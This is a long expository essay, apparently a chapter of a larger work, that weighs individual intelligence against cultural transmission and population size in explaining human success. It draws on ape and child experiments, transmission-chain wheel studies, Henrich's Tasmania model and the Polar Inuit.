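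Moving to a new place can make old knowledge useless, just as a change in climate can. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* models this by having people migrate between habitats that each require a different behaviour. The first people to enter an empty habitat have nobody local to copy, so someone must work out the new behaviour. But they can move a short distance at a time. People took about 10,000 years to spread the roughly 1,600 km from the latitude of Moscow to the Arctic Ocean, or about 4 km per generation on average. They probably moved in bursts, but most generations would have faced winters much like those their parents knew, whereas Franklin's crew had to cope with the whole change in environment at once.

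Chaotic weather does not greatly hinder learning from earlier generations, because the clothing that suits an Arctic winter can stay the same for centuries. Copying fails when long-term conditions change faster than people can revise the practices they inherited.

### How harmful beliefs spread

Cultural learning works best when people often follow local practice even where they would have reasoned differently, but the same habit makes them accept mistakes. Few people, for example, have tested their beliefs about what causes disease. Boyd notes that whether people blame tiny invisible organisms or witches depends on what those they grow up among believe.

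Respect for successful people can also spread unhelpful behavior. Learners who copy everything a good hunter does may pick up a useless ritual along with the hunting method. Boyd and colleagues suggest that admiration can reinforce itself until people risk their lives to climb icy mountains or withdraw into celibate seclusion. These choices may be worthwhile to those who make them, but they are hard to explain as ways to survive and have children.

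Even a slight bias can overwhelm the evidence when information passes through many people. Boyd and colleagues describe an experiment by Tom Griffiths and others in which each participant studied 50 pairs of numbers and then supplied the second number when given the first. Each person's answers became the training material for the next person. Some chains of participants began with pairs that formed a curve when plotted, and others began with random pairs. By the fifth person, every chain had settled on a rising straight line, whatever data it had started with.

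In that experiment, nobody could check an answer against the world. Mistakes are easier to correct when people can. A hunter soon notices that a new bow shoots badly, but a family that blames a witch for an illness may never see evidence against that belief, particularly if the patient recovers. Errors are therefore most likely to last when their effects are slow, rare or hard to trace. Some of the most valuable customs also have such effects. A cook who gave up every practice that nobody could explain might abandon some harmful ones, but would also lose valuable ones, such as adding wood ash to maize.

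## Tests of individual ability: apes, children and tool-improvement experiments

Researchers can directly test how much better humans reason than other apes, and whether the people who improve a tool understand how it works. Stories of stranded explorers can't show either, because they compare people with local knowledge to people without it.

### Apes and toddlers on the same tasks

If humans succeed mainly because they reason better, we might expect even a young child to outdo an ape at practical problems. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year and were years away from school. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts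 was larger. The other six were about other individuals, such as following someone's gaze or working out what they were trying to do.

If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have led on every kind of task. Herrmann and colleagues favour a different idea, the cultural intelligence hypothesis. It holds that children first develop special skills for learning from other people and then use them to acquire everything else, so at this age they should lead only on the social tasks. The average share of correct answers was:

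| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and got about twice as many answers right on the social ones. Much of that lead comes from one task, in which an experimenter showed how to solve a simple but not obvious problem. Without that task, which makes up a third of the social score, the children's lead falls from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large.

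The children and chimpanzees tied on causes and tools only because the chimpanzees' lead on one task offset the children's lead on the other three. In those three tasks, participants had to infer something before they acted, for example which container held a reward from the noise it made. The children averaged 80 percent on these and the chimpanzees 63. The fourth task was a single trial in which participants had to pull in a reward with a stick. About 74 percent of the chimpanzees managed it, compared with 23 percent of the children. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human skill may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would bring their results much closer to the view of Tooby and DeVore.

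A toddler is also a poor stand-in for an adult. Adults made the tools and did the hunting, and nobody doubts that they are better than chimpanzees at physical problems. According to the journal Science, quoted in Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. The tie on the physical tasks therefore partly resulted from that choice. Four-year-olds might have done better than the chimpanzees, whose average age was ten, on every task.

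If adults were tested instead, a high score could come from a better brain or from decades of language, tools and teaching. The children's results are good evidence that humans are unusually ready to learn from others at an early age, but we can infer little from them about how well an adult who grew up without other people would reason.

The testers were human, which may have helped the children on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same tasks found no evidence that apes do better with a partner of their own species. The apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects.

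### Copying steps that do nothing

Children copy so readily that they copy even actions that have no effect. In 2005, the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator pushed a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then used it to get the reward through an opening in the front. When the box was opaque, both chimpanzees and children copied both steps. When it was transparent, showing that the top hole led nowhere, the chimpanzees mostly skipped the useless step, but the children mostly kept it.

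Psychologists call the copying of unnecessary actions over-imitation. In 2007, Derek Lyons and colleagues trained children to point out silly, unnecessary actions and told them to leave such actions out, but the children kept copying them.

On this task the chimpanzees look like the better reasoners, but the children's habit suits a species that depends on unexplained methods such as adding wood ash to maize. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) gives a similar example, bitter manioc, a root crop that needs long soaking and toasting to remove cyanide. Even amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the years.

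According to *It's not who you know*, children choose strategically when to copy and when to explore, and can adopt more efficient solutions when a problem is new. They may copy a useless step to please an adult or fit in, so over-imitation doesn't prove that they misunderstand how the box works.

### Better wheels without better understanding

The cultural niche hypothesis predicts that adults, too, can improve a tool without understanding it. In 2019, Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and two colleagues published a test of this prediction with 140 students in Lille. The tool was a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes, and the students tried to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible.

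Two things determine the wheel's speed. It is easier to spin when the weights are near the hub, and it gets an early push when its centre of mass is high and towards the downhill side. The two partly conflict, because shifting the centre of mass means moving some weight outwards. Most students understand this physics poorly. With 12 positions on each spoke, there are 20,736 possible wheels, far too many to try.

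The students worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts and passed the last two wheels, with their speeds, to the next person. Each then took a test of understanding, predicting which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

In half of the 28 chains, participants inherited only the wheels and speeds. The first person's last wheel averaged 123.6 metres an hour, covering the track in about 29 seconds. By the fifth person, the average was 145.7 metres an hour, or about 25 seconds. This gain was roughly 70 percent of the possible improvement. The understanding score did not rise. It was 4.6 out of 10 for the first participants and 4.5 for the last.

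In the other 14 chains, participants also wrote down a theory for the next person, but their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both the hub and the centre of mass. Inheriting a theory about the hub alone narrowed what people tried, and they mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than others on test questions about the hub but worse on questions about the centre of mass, probably because they had never seen what moving it would do.

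In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the experiment, says that imperfect understanding is not the same as none. The students avoided arrangements that would have made the wheel worse in both respects, so they were not changing it at random. The experiment shows that a tool can improve while its makers' understanding stays the same, but not that people with no understanding would have improved it as fast.

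### The dispute over understanding

In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud argue that researchers have concentrated on the social side of technological progress and neglected the thinking behind it. They themselves emphasise technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects will behave and apply that knowledge to new cases.

According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, their team suspected a flaw in the Lille test. For each pair of wheels, participants could answer "no difference", which was never correct. Someone who assumed that all three answers were equally common would choose it a third of the time. This could have lowered the scores, but it would have done so for every generation, so it doesn't by itself explain why they failed to rise. The team built its own wheel and wrote two 24-question tests without that option. In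 data from early 2020, understanding rose along with speed.

In a later experiment, reported in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, participants received only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels, but the wheels still improved. According to the technical-reasoning account, people can work out the missing information by thinking about how the wheel works.

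A third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, ran the experiment with 90 participants in Gothenburg and reported the results in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). Wheels again got faster along the chains, and scores on the understanding test were unrelated to speed. But the theories that participants wrote for one another improved from the first person to the fourth, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measures the wrong skill, because participants practise building wheels but are tested on comparing them.

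However, these theories are weak evidence for individual reasoning. Everyone after the first person in a chain had read a predecessor's theory, so later theories may have been better because people copied and edited earlier ones. In that case, understanding accumulated through culture, as improvements to the wheels did.

### An experiment with nothing to understand

Finding that understanding rises with speed doesn't establish that it caused the improvement. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning*, therefore varied how much there was to understand. They ran two experiments with 450 people each, again in chains of five, and gave each chain one of three versions of the task:

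- a simulated wheel that participants could watch as it rolled
- four unlabelled sliders that secretly followed the wheel's physics, so participants could find a pattern but could not use what they knew about wheels
- four sliders with a fixed but random payoff for every setting, so there was no pattern to find

Payoffs rose along the chains in all three versions. With random payoffs, participants could only try settings and keep those that happened to give higher payoffs, so copying and selection were enough to produce some improvement.

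In the first experiment, people whose sliders followed a pattern they could find earned about 11 pence more per attempt, out of a maximum of 40, than people whose sliders were random. Part of this advantage was luck, because people tend to start with balanced settings, which happened to pay well. In the second experiment, the researchers made one weight heavier and rewarded the slowest wheel that still reached the bottom, so starting with balanced settings no longer gave an advantage. The benefit of a pattern fell to 3.9 pence, about as much as the random chains gained between their first person and their fifth.

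Most of this benefit came in the first three generations. In the second experiment, the best settings were close to settings at which the wheel would not roll, and participants' rough ideas were no longer precise enough to tell the two apart. Watching the wheel gave no measurable advantage over the patterned sliders in either experiment. This counts against Osiurak's view that reasoning about physical objects is a special ability, but not against the importance of reasoning in general.

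Copying can easily succeed in the random version, because payoffs will rise on average if people usually keep the better of the settings they have seen. The computer also told them each setting's exact payoff, whereas a hunter with a new bow has to judge whether a miss was due to the bow, the wind or a tired arm. Outside the laboratory, people may need causal reasoning just to recognise which tool is worth copying.

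Evidence from people who depend on their tools is less artificial. *Cultural evolution* (2021) describes a study of what Hadza hunters in Tanzania understand about the design and mechanics of their bows. The results suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding.

The two sides disagree less than their experiments suggest. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, do not doubt that humans reason in complex ways. They object that Osiurak and Reynaud neglect the time and energy people would need to acquire skills without special abilities for learning from others. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, still treats as open whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it.

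### What animals learn from one another

If copying can improve a tool without much understanding, other animals that copy might accumulate culture too. In 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues tested 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia with a box that dispensed peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and close the drawer. None of the chimpanzees worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and over the next three months 14 others learned the skill.

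The same year, Alice Bridges and colleagues reported a similar result for bumblebees. To reach sugar water in a box, the bees had to push one tab out of the way and then push another. No bee discovered this alone, even in colonies that had access to the box for up to 24 days. The researchers trained some bees by temporarily adding a reward for the first step. Of 15 untrained bees that then foraged alongside a trained one, five learned the whole sequence without getting that extra reward.

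These animals learned something they had failed to discover alone, an ability some researchers had thought only humans had. But human trainers supplied the invention, and no animal went on to improve it. The studies show that animals have one ability required for cumulative culture, but they don't show that animals build up complex skills over generations by themselves. Derex notes that proposed cases in nature, such as chimpanzee tools, typically lack the sustained growth in complexity seen in human culture.

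*The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that no one has seen chimpanzees accumulate more than about three to five tools or steps in a sequence. It attributes this mainly to how they live, since chimpanzees low in the hierarchy rarely get to watch skilled adults closely and so learn complex skills mostly from their mothers. When mothers are tolerant, young chimpanzees imitate them, for instance by caring for a rock as if it were an infant. If this is right, humans differ partly in being more tolerant of onlookers. But the chimpanzees that Herrmann and colleagues tested solved the problem only 10 percent of the time after watching a willing demonstrator, so lack of access to skilled adults is probably not the whole explanation.

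In 2025, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman proposed that human culture is unique in being open-ended, not in being cumulative. Derex describes an open-ended system as one that can keep producing new and increasingly diverse results. Homing pigeons show cumulative improvement that is not open-ended. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird of a pair with a novice, and successive pairs flew home by more direct routes. This improvement has to stop when the route is a straight line. Human technology has no such end point, because people can combine finished tools into new ones and each solution leads to further goals.

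The wheel in the Lille experiment has a best design, like the pigeon's route, and participants came close to it within five generations. They did not have to invent the wheel or decide that it was worth improving. Derex suggests that open-ended culture may require more demanding abilities, such as setting new goals, combining parts and drawing analogies. Jens Reimer drew an analogy when he based his kayak plate on ships' rudders. If invention depends more on these abilities than adjustment does, the wheel experiments understate what reasoning contributes.

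### How brains and culture shaped each other

Reasoning and culture are hard to compare partly because each affected the evolution of the other. Richerson and Boyd describe a "grey ceiling", a brain size at which a species would reproduce so slowly that it risked extinction. Human ancestors got past it because fathers, grandmothers and others helped feed mothers and children, and because tools and cooking gave them richer food. The shortest interval between human births is now little more than half that of other apes, despite humans' much larger brains.

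People learn cooking and toolmaking from one another, so culture helped to feed the human brain. Culture also affected genes. People who were best at learning their group's useful knowledge tended to leave more offspring, so genes for better learning spread, and better learners could then maintain still more knowledge. Biologists call this two-way process gene-culture coevolution. Milk digestion is a clear recent example. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, but genes that preserve it have become common in populations with a long history of dairying.

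This process explains how brains and culture could grow once both were present, but not how that growth began. Suppose a larger brain lets its owner learn complex techniques from others but leaves it with 10 percent fewer offspring, and each technique it learns adds 4 percent. With three techniques to learn, the owner has more offspring than it would with a smaller brain. But the first individual with such a brain finds none to learn, because nobody before it could learn them either, so it has fewer offspring. Natural selection would remove the larger brain before there was enough culture to make it an advantage.

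Boyd and Richerson analysed this problem in 1996 and suggested that the necessary abilities first evolved for some other purpose. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that humans first came to understand hidden causes by working out what others were thinking, and only later applied this ability to physical things. The original purpose could also have been individual problem-solving. Richerson and Boyd note that across many species, larger brains go with more individual learning and more social learning, perhaps because both rely on the same basic abilities. If so, a brain that grew because it was good at solving problems would already have been better at copying.

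The first tools were also simple enough to work out. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports that people with no experience of making baskets could make and improve them, and that teaching was useful but not essential. It attributes much of their success to causal reasoning. Someone who found a discarded tool next to the remains of a meal might similarly have guessed how to make and use it. Individual reasoning may therefore have been most important before tools became too complicated to reconstruct.

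Michael Muthukrishna, Joseph Henrich and colleagues explored the process in a computer model published in 2018. Each simulated individual inherited a brain size and a tendency to learn alone or from others. A larger brain lowered its chance of survival but could hold more knowledge, which raised that chance. In many runs, brain size and knowledge grew for a while and then levelled off, as they seem to have done in most animals. They drove each other far upwards only under narrow conditions, which included very accurate copying and surroundings where extra knowledge greatly improved survival.

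The model shows that human brains could have grown this way and helps explain why such growth is rare. It can't establish that they did, because it relies on assumptions about what the brain was for and how much of a burden it was. A model in which individual problem-solving brought greater benefits might also produce large brains.

### Why the credit has no fixed shares

Suppose, for illustration, that what a species can achieve is its individual ability multiplied by its accumulated knowledge. If chimpanzees score 1 on each, their total is 1. If humans score 3 for ability and 100 for knowledge, their total is 300. Raising only the chimpanzees' ability to the human level would add 2 points, and raising only their knowledge would add 99. The other 198 points of the 299-point difference appear only when both rise, so they can't be meaningfully divided between the two factors.

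Copying and reasoning are even harder to separate in real people. *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning* argues that people need causal understanding even to copy how someone else uses a tool. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others* reports that brain areas involved in technical reasoning are active while people watch others make tools. That fits the argument, although activity in an area doesn't prove that copying depends on it. Richerson and Boyd count individual learning among the forces of cultural evolution, particularly when an innovation is new and there are few people to copy.

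Raising an ape like a human child tests how much the brain matters when upbringing is kept roughly the same. In the late 1940s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home much as they would have raised a child. She learned to say only about four words, partly because of chimpanzee vocal anatomy. Later apes learned more than a hundred signs or symbols, but no ape raised among people has come close to acquiring their language and technology. Human abilities therefore depend on having a human brain as well as on what people learn from others, such as the local knowledge that Franklin's crew lacked.

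### Two different gaps

Explaining human success can mean explaining the gap between humans and chimpanzees or the gap between people today and people 50,000 years ago. Biology must explain a large part of the first gap, since human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and raising the chimpanzee Viki in a human home did not make up for that.

The difference between ancient and modern people arose without any comparable change in the brain. Human brains 50,000 years ago were at least as large as they are now. Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the science and advanced technology that make modern humans look so far superior to chimpanzees developed after that. Early humans presumably had a similar potential to learn physics, but nobody could teach it to them. Their potential may not have been identical, since human genes have changed somewhat. But children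 from present-day foraging societies learn mathematics when they go to school, which suggests that a foraging past is no obstacle to learning it.

Both gaps help explain human dominance over other species. Foragers spread over most of the Earth without writing, metal tools or science, so some change in the human mind since our common ancestor with chimpanzees had enormous ecological effects. The tests of apes and children suggest that this change included a much greater readiness to learn from others and probably a better grasp of hidden causes.

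Farming, cities and industry came later, and they account for much of humans' effect on other species today. Individual minds had changed so little by then that this later growth is poor evidence for the power of a better individual mind. We have to look for its causes in things that did change, such as the number of people, the connections between them and the climate.

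## Whether large, connected populations did the work

The human population has grown at least a thousandfold since people left Africa. Some researchers think that this growth, together with more contact between groups, caused much of the success that others credit to intelligence. They regard a connected population as a collective brain, the unit that produces and stores innovations.

*Modelling effects of inter-group contact* describes several ways that population size and contact between groups could expand a toolkit. A large population contains more people who might invent something, and it is less likely to lose a technique because more people know it. When groups meet, they can combine their tools into new ones. Ten tools can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of tools, even if most of them are useless.

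*United We Improve* (Yong, 2013) quotes Joseph Henrich as saying that "for producing fancy tools and complexity, it's better to be social than smart." If he is right, simple tools are poor evidence of low intelligence. Neanderthals, for example, may have made simpler tools than modern humans because they lived in smaller, more scattered groups.

### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, expressed part of the claim as an equation. Suppose N people know how to make nets, with varying skill, and every learner in the next generation copies the best of them. Most learners end up less skilled than the person they copied, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Henrich assumes their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The most common result falls short of the copied person's skill by α,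 and β measures how widely the results spread.

The change in average skill then follows in three steps:

1. The best of N people is better than the average person by β ln N.
2. Learners who copy the best person fall short by α − 0.577β on average. (The long tail of good results pulls the average above the most common result, which is where the 0.577 comes from.)
3. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change per generation: −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

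Skill therefore grows only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to copy. When it is 7, about one learner in 1,100 does better than the model, and when it is 8, about one in 3,000. A population needs enough learners to produce such people regularly:

| α/β | Learners needed for skill to grow | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +1.26β |
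| 7 | 616 | +0.26β |
| 8 | 1,674 | −0.74β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −1.74β |

Variation in people's mistakes helps, because if everyone went wrong in the same way, nobody would do better than the person they copied. After a fall in population, people can keep getting better at easier crafts while they lose harder ones, as happens with 800 learners. Henrich expects the decline to stop when people settle for simpler tools that they can copy more accurately.

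### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, spear-throwers and boomerangs. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, leaves out children and older people, and assumes that men and women learned different crafts, which gives about 800 learners for each skill.

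The Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing tools, but others disappeared. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then vanish from the record. Fish bones disappear about 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them. Their stone tools, however, became somewhat finer. This mixture of gains and losses fits the model only loosely, because nobody has measured α or β for these tools.

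Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because they had better options. Hunting seals and seabirds may have been more worthwhile than fishing, and grease on the skin may have kept out the weather better than clothing. In reply, Henrich compares the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived even further from the equator and also hunted seals and birds. The Fuegians greased their skin too, but they still sewed capes and moccasins and fished with nets and barbed spears. They made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it unlikely that a cold, wet climate made such tools useless, although the two places may have differed in other important ways.

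Vaesen, Collard and colleagues raise a more serious objection in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They say that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. The Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder. If they are right, the Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept more difficult ones, the opposite of what the model predicts.

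Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answer in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that critics should consider the whole set of skills a tool belongs to. Tasmanians probably used some of their bone tools to make warm clothing, which is much harder than sharpening a bone. The two sides also disagree about the island's boats, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy canoes and Henrich calls crude rafts that women often had to swim beside and pull.

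Even the evidence that Tasmanians fished is uncertain, because the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Henrich questions this because seal bones continue through the later record while fish bones do not. Bone tools certainly disappeared, but it is unclear how many harder skills disappeared with them, so Tasmania is a weak test of whether populations lose the hardest skills first.

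### The Polar Inuit

The loss of technology among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland is better documented. Boyd and colleagues report that an epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of the older, more knowledgeable people, and that the survivors followed custom and buried the dead with their belongings. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or leisters (the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used to catch fish). Their snow houses lacked the usual long entrance tunnels. They could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught few of the fish that filled the local streams.

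In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed the Polar Inuit how to make the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow. Their new kayaks were broad like those of Baffin Island, but over the next half century the design changed back towards the slimmer kayaks of West Greenland.

The Polar Inuit's loss of tools is stronger evidence against individual invention than the fate of Franklin's crew. The crew had less than two years in a strange place, while the Polar Inuit had about 40 years in a habitat they knew and could not work out how to make the missing tools, even though they remembered them. The case gives less support to Henrich's equation, which describes a slow decline through imperfect copying, because the epidemic probably killed the experts within a few years.

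Populations can also recover skills they have lost. Henrich describes how people on the Banks Islands in the Pacific lost the skill of making canoes and had begun to recover it by the mid-nineteenth century, though their new canoes were still crude.

### Whether people learn as the model assumes

Henrich's result depends on learners seeking out skilled people to learn from. Vaesen and colleagues point out that if everyone copies only their parents, or does what most people do, a larger population brings no advantage in skill. They cite field studies in which foragers learned mainly from their parents.

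Henrich had already considered learners who usually copy their parents and only occasionally the best person. If they copy the best person in a share p of cases, the whole equation is multiplied by p. Skill then changes more slowly, but growth still requires the same number of learners unless p is zero. Henrich and colleagues argue that people usually learn the basics at home and later improve by watching experts. For example, the Aka foragers of central Africa said they had learned most skills from their parents, but young men learned elephant hunting from great hunters. The Aka had also recently taken up the crossbow, which could not have spread through parents alone. This answers the objection fairly well, since even a little learning from experts is enough.

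The definition of complexity is harder to settle. In Henrich's model, a skill is complex if it is hard to copy. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) tried a definition from the economist Herbert Simon, based on how much the parts of a thing depend on one another. With this definition, they found that population size mattered much less.

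Vaesen and colleagues add that a group can lose skill without losing the tool. If a village's nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100, its people may keep using nets or practise more. Henrich and colleagues reply that losing a single skill can make some tools useless, as when an archer cannot make a bowstring.

They also cite a 2015 study by Adrian Bell that estimated α and β for women in Tonga learning a difficult weaving technique. The estimates suggest that learners could easily lose the skill if their instructors were not good enough. Tongans had lost the technique after European contact, and weavers had to begin reconstructing it from a tattered museum specimen.

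### Comparing toolkits across societies

If the model is right, larger populations should have more elaborate tools. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), which compares the fishing tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef had one part and a baited crab trap had 16, according to the science writer Matt Ridley. Islands with more people had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones.

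*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found the same pattern among 40 groups of small-scale farmers and herders. Population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in how many kinds of food-getting tools they had, and 39 percent of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. The risk of food shortages made no significant difference after accounting for population size.

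The result is different for hunter-gatherers. *Risk, mobility or population size?* (Collard, Buchanan and colleagues, 2013) compared groups in western North America and found no effect of population size. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population against at least one other explanation, and only two supported an effect of population size. In four of the other six, environmental risk was the only factor related to complexity.

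Henrich and colleagues object that several of the six studies used the same or similar data, and that one contained no statistical test. They also think the hunter-gatherer studies measured the wrong thing. In the model, N is the number of people who share techniques, which may be far larger than the local population. Many of the North American groups traded with one another, and some used the same shell money. Collard's sample treated nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although they spoke the same language and intermarried. Henrich and colleagues compare this to looking for a link between the size of American cities and how many kinds of tools their residents use.

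The population figures were doubtful too. Henrich and colleagues checked the figures for 15 Californian groups against an older survey, and only one matched. For one group, the two estimates were 360 and 3,900 people. With errors that large, a study could easily miss a real effect.

These criticisms make the negative results much less informative, but the results still don't support the theory. If researchers can explain away any negative result by pointing to contacts that nobody measured, the theory is very hard to test. The positive results have problems as well. Better fishing tools can feed more people, so the tools may have caused the large populations. Larger societies also have more specialists, who can spend longer mastering one craft, and Vaesen and colleagues note that neither of the two supportive studies accounted for this specialization.

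Evidence from languages avoids some of these problems, because extra words don't increase a population's food supply. Henrich and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Polynesian languages, which found that larger populations gained new words faster and smaller ones lost words faster. This is good evidence that population size affects what people collectively remember, although learning a word is much easier than learning to build a kayak.

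Researchers have also tried to link population growth to the spread of more complex tools and art during the last ice age. A 2009 study by Adam Powell and colleagues concluded that such tools and art appeared when regions reached a certain population density. Vaesen and colleagues reply that, according to later genetic estimates, the population was shrinking in Africa and at a historic low in Europe when the change occurred in each place. Genetic estimates of ancient population sizes are too uncertain to settle the question.

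### Experiments with groups of different sizes

In the laboratory, researchers can set the size of a group themselves. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had men play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The game began with demonstrations of how to make an arrowhead, which was easy, and a fishing net, which was difficult but earned more. Players could then see how well the others in their group were doing and choose whom to copy. The table shows how many groups had nobody making nets by the end. The last column gives the result to expect if each player had a 20 percent chance of still making nets, whatever the size of the group:

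| Group size | Groups with no net-makers left | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 of 15 (53%) | 64% |
| 4 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 41% |
| 8 | 2 of 12 (17%) | 17% |
| 16 | 1 of 12 (8%) | 3% |

Larger groups kept the difficult skill far more often. But Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups performed worse than expected if their members had behaved like members of small groups. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answers that this calculation wrongly treats players in the same group as independent. Individuals in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference could be due to chance.

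The table suggests that most of the effect arose simply because a large group is more likely to include at least one person who still has the skill. That is a real advantage, because the others can learn from that person. If 16 people played as eight separate pairs, about half the pairs would lose the skill and have nobody to relearn it from.

Other experiments tested whether having more people to copy improves performance. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes one by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, in which chains of participants learned tasks such as tying complicated knots. Chains in which each person could learn from five predecessors made much more progress than those with only one. *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (Kempe and Mesoudi, 2014) reports a similar advantage with jigsaw puzzles.

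An experiment with paper planes gave the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, planes flew further over the generations when each participant saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four. Participants who saw more planes had better ones to copy but may have been unable to keep track of so many details. More examples therefore help only if learners can tell which to copy and remember how it works.

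### Size and connection

A population can be large but divided into groups that rarely meet. *The origins of human cumulative culture* estimates that a male chimpanzee may see about 20 adult males use tools in its lifetime, while a male hunter-gatherer may see more than 300. Using those numbers as N, Henrich's equation implies that chimpanzees could maintain skills with an α/β of up to 3.6, and hunter-gatherers up to 6.3, even if both copied equally well.

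Hunter-gatherers meet so many people because they keep moving and maintain friendships over long distances. Families move between camps every 16 days on average. Among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, a person may exchange gifts with 15 partners, some of them 100 miles away. About 70 percent of people's possessions came from such exchanges. A band of 30 people may therefore have access to the knowledge of several hundred.

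More contact can narrow the range of ideas and skills in a population. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, ran a computer experiment in which people and programs worked together to make virtual objects. They made the most complex objects when the population was large but only partly connected. In a fully connected population, everyone can quickly adopt the same solution, which leaves fewer different ideas to combine. In a simulation in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, larger populations kept more skills, but more connected ones became better at a smaller range of them.

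Derex and Boyd also found that reasoning was important for innovation, although groups made more complex objects than any individual could make alone in the same time. Their experiment therefore supports the idea of a collective brain in which the members' own abilities still matter.

### What numbers can explain

Numbers alone cannot explain human success. Earth has something like 20 quadrillion ants and vastly more bacteria, and neither accumulates technology. Termites build mounds, and Boyd and colleagues describe a single-celled amoeba that builds a shell from grains of sand, but these abilities come from genetic evolution rather than from copying others. Large numbers help bacteria adapt because more individuals mean more mutations, but the changes they accumulate are genetic.

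In Henrich's equation, a large population helps little if a species copies badly. If α/β were 40, skill would grow only with more than 130 quadrillion learners, over six times the number of ants on Earth. Reducing α/β from 8 to 7 lets a population maintain the same skill with 63 percent fewer people. Better teaching, language or understanding of what an expert is doing can therefore make up for having far fewer learners.

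Population growth also brings diminishing returns in the model. A thousand learners can maintain a skill with a difficulty (α/β) of 7.5, and a million can maintain one with a difficulty of 14.4, so a thousandfold increase in population does not quite double the difficulty they can manage. Real populations may do better, because the model leaves out new combinations of tools and the specialists that a large society can support.

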